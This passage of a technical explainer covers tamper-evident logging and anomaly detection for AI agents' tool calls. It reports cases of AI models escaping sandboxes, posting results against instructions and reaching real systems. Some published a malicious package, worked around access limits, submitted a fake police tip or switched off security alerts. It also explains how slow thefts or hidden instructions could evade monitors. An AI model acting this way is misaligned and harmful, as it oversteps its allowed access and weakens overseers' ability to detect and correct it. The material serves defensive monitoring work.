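The gateway can link its entries so that later changes leave a trace. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that runs on a separate machine and decides whether agents may make each tool call. It calculates a hash for every log entry from the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its content:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, content of entry n)

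SHA-256 is a standard hash function that anyone can run, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The table shows a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web search: "battery connector recall 2026" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Document search: "unreleased prices" | 7c1e | a94b |
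| 3 | Page fetch: a supplier's website | a94b | 3d60 |

Suppose an administrator wants to hide the document search and changes its text to "supplier addresses".

1. The new text of entry 2 gives the hash e2f7, but the log still has a94b, so a check fails at entry 2.
2. If the administrator replaces a94b with e2f7, the check fails at entry 3, which still has a94b as its previous hash.
3. If the administrator corrects that too, entry 3's own hash changes from 3d60 to 58c9.
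4. The administrator writes 58c9 into the log, and the whole chain passes the check.

A hash chain reveals tampering only if the attacker can't rewrite all the later entries. Someone with full control of the log can rewrite them undetected, because a program can recalculate a million hashes within seconds.

This administrator can't change a copy of 3d60 that somebody else holds. *aiAuthZ* suggests keeping the latest hash in storage that locks files against changes, or in a transparency log, a public record that allows only additions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that logs kept within an operator's own systems may show tampering, but an outsider still has to trust the operator.

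The outside copy also shows whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the log, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The copy protects only the entries that existed when the company made it. If the company sends out the latest hash once an hour, an administrator can rewrite up to an hour of recent entries undetected.

### Shorter proofs with a Merkle tree

To check one entry against a hash chain's latest hash, an auditor needs every later entry. If a log held a million entries of 1 kB each, the auditor could have to read 1 GB, most of it about other employees' work.

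A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. For a log of eight entries, the gateway builds the tree like this:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes, then a single hash called the root.

The company stores the root elsewhere, as it would a chain's latest hash. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, it gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the stored root. The auditor doesn't have to read any other entry.

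In a Merkle tree of n entries, proving that the log contains a given entry takes about log2(n) hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies Merkle trees to agents' actions, cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. A similar proof can show that a newer version of a log contains all of an older version, unchanged. The web already uses Merkle trees in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

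### Calls that nobody logged

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only the entries the gateway wrote. A call that bypassed the gateway has no entry, and a false entry gets a valid hash like any other. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider write false ones. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in another 14, and the chain passed its check in all 28.

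*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that combines both methods, excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a gateway that checks agents' calls against signed permissions, claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. The auditor can use its hashes to check that nobody removed an entry after the gateway wrote it, but not that every call went through the gateway.

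Zhao proves that an auditor can't tell from a log alone whether it is complete, by comparing two possible histories. Suppose the assistant makes 80 searches in one history and the gateway logs them all. In the other, it makes 81 searches and one bypasses the log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who declares the first complete must also declare the second complete, which would be wrong. Signatures don't help, because they cover the same 80 entries in both cases.

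A second record that the agent's program doesn't write can reveal changes to the program's own record. Dai and colleagues recorded the messages between each agent's program and its model, then compared them with the program's record. On runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It found 109 of 115 altered records in five formats. The researchers ran the agents in a sandbox where all these messages passed through their recorder. A company would have to make sure that its own agents had no other route to the model.

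The research assistant's company already has other records to compare with the gateway's log, including the search provider's usage reports and the document store's access log. Suppose the gateway logged 38 searches and the search provider bills for 41. The extra three could be automatic retries by the tool server, searches by another program on the same account, or calls that bypassed the gateway. If every request carried its call identifier and each agent had its own account, the company could tell which explanation was correct. In Zhao's example, a mail server delivered four emails but the agent's log contained only three. People also used the agent's account, so nobody could establish who had sent the fourth.

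A claim about a quota is much easier to disprove than to support. Suppose the company states that no session made more than 100 web searches in November. One session with 101 allowed searches disproves this. To support it, the company needs evidence that covers every search in November, so a storage fault that destroys an hour of records may leave the question open. Zhao advises auditors to report such a claim as undecidable and name the missing record.

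### Private data in the log

An audit log is a single store of the queries that the company wanted to keep private. If hidden instructions make the assistant include a password in a web search, the log stores the password too. The company should at least keep the log out of the assistant's document search.

The gateway can redact secrets before it writes an entry, for example by replacing a card number with "card number, 16 digits". An investigator would then know that a card number had left the company but not whose it was, so the company couldn't warn the customer. Redaction also misses encoded numbers, as the filters on outgoing requests do.

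Hashing a sensitive argument preserves more evidence, because an investigator can hash every card number the company holds and look for a match. *Mandato* stores hashes of sensitive arguments so that the company can later reveal the original text and prove that it matches the hash.

But a thief who obtains the log can test guesses in the same way. If a query consists of one of 1,000 customers' names, the thief needs at most 1,000 guesses. At an assumed ten billion guesses a second, trying all 10^16 possible 16-digit numbers would take about 12 days. A keyed hash prevents this, because nobody can calculate it without a secret key, which the company should store away from the log. Even with a keyed hash, an investigator can't read a hashed query or search for part of one. If an attacker splits a password across ten searches, the hashes of those searches won't match the hash of the password.

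Another option is to encrypt the arguments and restrict who can read them. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and can disclose them one at a time. Staff who check the bill could see tools, times and sizes, while anyone wanting to read a query would need a second person's approval. Waiting for approval slows an investigation, possibly while a leak continues. The people who administer the assistant shouldn't control its log, because an insider could switch off logging to prepare for later misuse, as Dehghantanha warns.

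Full results take up little storage, so the main reason to delete them is the privacy risk of keeping them for a long time. At an illustrative four bytes per token, an average web page of 2,500 tokens takes 10 kB, so 1,000 sessions with 100 fetches each fill only 1 GB. Once the text is deleted, however, it can't be recovered from the hash. If the owner of a hostile page has since changed it, nobody can find out what the hidden instructions were.

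The company might keep full text for 30 days and the other fields for a year. Someone who discovered a leak 60 days after it happened could then see when the assistant searched and how many bytes it sent, but not the text.

Deleting text would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by including a hash of the sensitive text in the chain instead of the text itself. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted text, keeps the rest of the entry, and logs the erasure. The chain still passes its check, and the log still shows what the system decided about each call.

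### Logging standards

The OpenTelemetry standard has common field names for AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields for model calls, including the conversation's identifier, the type of any error, and the numbers of tokens read, written and cached. It makes recording the full messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. The list has no field for a limiter's decision or the remaining quota, so the company would have to add its own.

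The field names may still change. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

Operators who use OpenTelemetry to find slow or faulty programs often keep only a sample of their records to save money. An audit log has to keep every record, because a missing one could be the search that leaked a password.

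### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

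According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Deleting the text of queries after 30 days could therefore cause these organisations legal trouble.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them but left the wording of Articles 12 and 26 unchanged. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

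A research assistant that looks up battery recalls is unlikely to count as high-risk, but it probably would if the company's personnel department used it to rank job applicants.

The European Union attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards. According to Zhao, a European standard on AI logging was still awaiting approval at the end of September 2026, and an international one had reached its final draft. Zhao mainly criticizes Article 12 for requiring records without specifying which ones would settle a particular claim. A company that wants to prove that its gateway enforced a quota has to decide for itself which records would show this.

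## What can be detected from the logs, and how quickly?

A program that reads an agent's log can catch a simple loop within seconds. A single harmful call among thousands of sessions is much harder to find. In 2026, Anthropic took between two and seven months to find several incidents in its own records. Detectors can also raise a hundred false alarms for every real one.

### Alarms at a fixed threshold

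The simplest detector counts one type of event in the log and raises an alarm when the count reaches a fixed number. The session can continue while somebody investigates, so the company can set the alarm threshold lower than it would set a quota. This kind of detector works best for events that are rare in honest sessions.

Suppose honest sessions with the research assistant average 0.5 requests for documents the employee isn't allowed to read, and that these requests are independent. (All figures for the assistant's detectors are illustrative.) If the alarm goes off at three refused requests, about 14,400 of every million honest sessions will trigger it. At five, only about 170 will. A hijacked session that requests 30 forbidden documents triggers the alarm at either threshold, so the lower one improves detection very little. Real refusals tend to come in clusters, because one wrong folder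 permission can cause a dozen, so the company should test a threshold on its own past logs before relying on it.

The number of different destinations a session contacts is another useful count. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet during a test before it broke into one company's application. An alarm set to go off at 100 destinations would have caught the scan when it was about 1% complete.

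### Small changes that last

A thief who knows or guesses the threshold can stay below it. Suppose an employee normally makes 20 document searches a day, with a standard deviation of five, and the alarm goes off above 35. If the employee starts making five extra searches a day to copy documents, most days won't set off the alarm.

A cumulative-sum test adds up small increases over time. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for checking the output of factories. Each day, the detector updates a running total S from the day's count x:

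new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

The allowance k, here 22.5, is usually halfway between the normal level and the level the company wants to catch. On an ordinary day x is below k, so the total S falls back towards zero. The detector raises an alarm when S passes a limit h, here 25.

| Day | Document searches | Above or below 22.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 27 | +4.5 | 6 |
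| 3 | 23 | +0.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 26 | +3.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 28 | +5.5 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 25 | +2.5 | 18 |
| 7 | 29 | +6.5 | 24.5 |
| 8 | 24 | +1.5 | 26 |

The alarm goes off on day eight, although no day came near 35 searches. If daily searches follow a bell curve, the test takes about ten working days on average to catch this increase, compared with about 44 for the fixed threshold. Either detector would raise a false alarm about an honest employee less than once in 700 working days, which is still roughly one false alarm a month across forty employees.

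A more patient thief can take more before the alarm:

| Extra searches a day | Average working days to an alarm | Extra searches by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 52 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |

The company could catch smaller increases by lowering k or h, but this would cause more false alarms. It should also run the test on each employee's total across all sessions, because a thief could otherwise hide the increase by splitting it among several sessions. The test detects only a change, so it can miss an employee who has copied documents since the first day and has no honest period for comparison. It will also raise a false alarm when an employee legitimately reads more documents after moving to a research-heavy project.

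### Repeated calls without progress

Loops are easier to detect because the agent repeats the same calls. The gateway can hash each call's tool name and arguments, ignoring trivial differences such as capitalization, and compare the hash with those of the last 20 calls. If the same call has returned the same result several times, the agent is probably stuck.

The accounting agent in Mandiant's report made more than four paid calls a second for almost an hour. If its calls kept failing with the same error, a rule that paused the session after ten identical errors would have stopped it in about two and a half seconds, at a cost of about $33. A quota of 100 calls would have taken ten times as long to stop it.

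Agents often reword a failed call, which changes the hash, so the gateway can also count how many new records or pages the last 15 calls returned and raise an alarm if there were none. Some legitimate work also triggers this alarm, for instance when an agent checks every minute whether a report is ready, so the operator has to exempt tools meant for waiting.

Neither check would reliably catch the malicious tool server that Zhou and colleagues built, because it requested a different segment each time and reported progress after each one. A thief copying the document store would also pass easily, because every search returns new records, which count as progress.

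### Models that read the transcript

A language model can read the employee's question alongside the assistant's calls and judge whether the calls fit the question, which can't be determined by counting them. If the question is about battery recalls and the assistant searches the private documents for unreleased prices, a monitor given the question can reasonably flag the search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that outside testers give their monitors the scope of each exercise for this purpose.

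A monitor may need to read the whole session, because each step can look harmless on its own. According to the Indian Express article *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* (2026), OpenAI told one of its internal models to post some results only on Slack. The model spent over an hour finding weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that judges the full sequence of actions and can stop a session automatically.

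At the earlier illustrative price, having a monitor read a finished session of 100 page fetches once costs about 77 cents. Rereading the whole transcript after every call would cost about $39, roughly as much as running the agent. The monitor could instead read only the latest calls and a short summary of the earlier ones, but then it might miss a pattern spread over the session.

An attacker can hide instructions on a web page to target the monitor as well as the agent, since both are language models that may read the page. The company can reduce this risk by showing the monitor only the agent's calls, not the pages it fetched, but the monitor may then be unable to tell why the agent suddenly changed what it was doing.

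Models have had trouble with similar reading tasks. They missed almost all of the attacks that Zhou and colleagues designed to run up an agent's bill. When Dai and colleagues showed them altered records, the models either missed many of them or wrongly flagged many genuine records, though looking for a forged record is a different task from looking for a misbehaving agent.

### Why most alarms are false

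Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, and its detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would flag about ten harmful sessions (10 × 0.99) and about 1,000 harmless ones (999,990 × 0.001), so only about one in a hundred flagged sessions would be harmful.

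In general, if a share p of sessions is harmful, the detector catches a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of honest sessions, the share of alarms that are real is:

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. The table keeps detection at 99% and changes only f.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
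|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 10 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about a month of full-time work to check the alarms in the middle row. A company with 1,000 sessions a week would get one false alarm a week and a real one about every two years, so its staff would dismiss about a hundred alarms in a row before a real one came. Anthropic had this kind of problem when its automated monitors flagged some faulty training tasks and human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives.

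The rate of harmful sessions depends on the agent and its work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives rates from the company's monitoring. The model got around a restriction in less than 0.01% of its responses (fewer than 100 per million) and transferred data without permission in less than 0.0002% (fewer than two per million). These rates include only the cases that the monitoring caught, so the true rates could be higher.

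PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* points out that if agents carry out a million tasks a day, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks will happen about 100 times a day.

A larger share of alarms will be real if the company checks only sessions where harm is more likely. Jha and colleagues found that agents misbehave much more often after an error. Suppose 10,000 of the million sessions include a refused call, and eight of the ten harmful sessions are among them. Checking only those 10,000 would produce about ten false alarms and eight real ones. The other two harmful sessions would go unchecked, so the company has to decide whether the saved work is worth missing them.

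A second check on flagged sessions can also reduce false alarms. If it catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, the 1,000 false alarms fall to about ten. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but if both are language models reading the same transcript, the same sentence may well cause both to err.

False alarms also matter less if the response to them disrupts little work. Investigating 1,000 sessions is a lot of work, but pausing 1,000 out of a million to ask the employee a question interrupts only 0.1% of them, whereas the quota of 100 searches in the earlier lognormal example stopped 9% of honest sessions. A detector can therefore raise too many false alarms to investigate and still be accurate enough to pause sessions, provided the employee who answers the question isn't the suspect.

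### A search through 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which its models practise attacking simulated systems. In six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, a model had reached the open internet and gained access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

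The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look. The earliest dated from April, so nearly all of the three-month delay passed before anyone looked. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

Even fast detection may not prevent harm. In one of the incidents, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. The registry's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

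The first review was also incomplete. It relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant records, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found these runs in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

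Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and examined them in two stages:

1. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to complete the second stage. A model makes such a search possible, but the result depends on the reliability of both stages. The first would have dropped any transcript in which internet access left no recognisable sign, and in the second, Claude was judging the conduct of other Claude models.

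The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could run a search this large, and that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them. A company that rarely searches its logs will therefore report incidents late, without necessarily breaking any rule.

### The false police tip

Further review found less serious cases, which Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) divides into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

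The trade publication Search Engine Journal describes the incidents in more detail. In the server case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool and used the flaw to finish its calculations. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after either the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In two cases, Claude Mythos 5 reached paid data by using access tokens that public websites had exposed. Several models also got around a length limit on some of the company's fetch tools.

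Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The agents in Jha and colleagues' tests did much the same.

The police tip had a different cause. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. On 18 July, the model wrote in the form that it might have information about the case and had seen someone matching the suspect's description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

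The model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting a form. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was probably writing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive the police.

Anthropic found the fake murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after its AI model sent it, and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and the department learned of it only from Anthropic. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

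Most of the detectors described above would have missed this tip. It took one submission, so a count would have stayed low and there was no loop to find. A monitor that only compared the model's actions with a list of forbidden ones could have passed it too. Catching it would have required either a monitor able to recognise that a made-up eyewitness account shouldn't go to the police, or an operator's rule against submitting forms on live websites, which needs fewer resources and is more dependable.

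### Blocking a call before it runs

Anthropic has since moved from reviewing transcripts afterwards towards stopping calls before they run. Before August, it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally had programs review only a sample of transcripts after the tests finished. Sampling is a good way to find common problems but often misses rare ones. If a company checks a random 5% of its sessions and ten are harmful, it has a 60% chance of checking none of the ten.

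By the end of August, Anthropic was monitoring its cybersecurity tests with a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious. It is meant to detect a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. If the classifier flags a tool call, it blocks the call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic built a similar classifier for training and modified it so that it wouldn't reward models for evading the monitor. Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, so a careless penalty for getting caught could teach a model to avoid detection.

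After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its measures reliably catch such behaviour. It also dropped some public tests, moved others offline and restricted what Claude can do with its web fetch tool. According to Search Engine Journal, new measures that detect and block these behaviours now cover most tests and most internal use of Anthropic's frontier models as agents. The measures blocked all of the reported cases when Anthropic tried them on those cases.

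That result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the measures, so new cases would be better evidence. If a detector catches all of 300 independent test cases that its designers hadn't seen, they can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of cases like them. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% of honest sessions set off an alarm, they would need about 3,000 such sessions with no alarms.

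Waiting for real attacks to test the alarms takes too long. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that rare failures may take a long time to observe, and that monitors may miss some of them. If ten sessions in a million are harmful, the research assistant's company needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of having at least one in its records, which would take almost six years at 1,000 sessions a week. OpenAI therefore has other agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves, which also lets it test whether its safeguards still work. The research assistant's company could similarly plant hidden instructions on test pages and check whether its alarms go off.

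A classifier that blocks calls has less information than one that reads the log later, because it has to judge each call before the call's result and the rest of the session exist. It can stop a search that contains a password, if it recognises the password, but when an agent spells out a key through 78 link choices, the third choice looks like ordinary browsing. An operator can use both, with a fast check before each call and a slower one that reads the session as it grows.

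### How much an agent can do before anyone responds

When a detector works only after the fact, the damage depends on how many calls the agent can make in the meantime. Let D be the time from the first harmful call to the moment the session stops. A token bucket with capacity b and refill rate r allows at most b + rD calls in that time, and a quota allows at most Q in the whole session. The number of harmful calls is therefore at most:

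min(Q, b + rD)

With b = 20, r = 10 a minute and a delay of five minutes, the rate limit allows 20 + 50 = 70 calls. The quota of 100 is higher, so the limit is 70. For web searches, at 90 bytes each, the bound works out like this:

| Delay | Allowed by the rate limit | Allowed with the quota too | Most data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 25 | 25 | 2,250 bytes |
| 5 minutes | 70 | 70 | 6,300 bytes |
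| 8 minutes | 100 | 100 | 9,000 bytes |
| 1 hour | 620 | 100 | 9,000 bytes |
| 72 days | about 1,037,000 | 100 | 9,000 bytes |

The quota limits the session after eight minutes, so an alarm that brings a response in an hour protects that session no better than one that brings a response in 72 days.

The delay between the call and the stop includes the time it takes for the detector to collect enough evidence, for the alert to reach someone, and for that person to understand it and act. If this takes 20 minutes and the company wants to allow at most 60 searches in that time, the refill rate can be at most (60 − 20) / 20, or two a minute. Honest employees would find that slow. The company would do better to let the gateway pause the session as soon as the alert is raised, and have a person decide later whether it may continue.

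An alert can also fail to arrive. OpenAI reports that one of its agents switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to include monitoring notifications. Alerts about an agent should be sent through a channel that the agent can't change. A daily test alert would show whether the channel still works.

A slower response can still prevent later sessions. If one employee may make 300 searches a day, a thief using that employee's account could make 21,600 in 72 days, almost eight times as many as it takes to leak the list of 10,000 email addresses. Leaking the list would take ten days, so an alarm on the second day would protect most of the addresses, even though it would come far too late to stop the first session.

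### Activity too slow to notice

The bound depends on the detector eventually going off. If the thief's activity stays below every threshold, D has no upper limit, so b + rD grows past Q and only the quota limits the thief. An agent that makes one search every ten minutes never comes close to the rate limit, but it uses up its 100 searches in less than 17 hours.

The same is true across sessions, where the allowance resets each day. A cumulative-sum test on searches would quickly catch an employee who went from 20 a day to 300. To avoid detection, a thief would have to make only a few extra searches a day. At five a day, leaking the email list would take 556 working days, and the test would probably raise an alarm long before then. Detection therefore hinders a thief who wants a lot of data, but not one who needs only a single search.

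The company can add a quota over a longer period to limit thefts that are too slow for the detector and too large for one session. Its daily limit of 300 searches allows 6,300 in a month of 21 working days, while an employee who averages 20 a day uses about 420. A monthly limit of 1,000 would still be more than twice what that employee uses, and a busy employee could ask for a higher one. The thief would need until the third month to finish the list, even if the searches looked like honest work.
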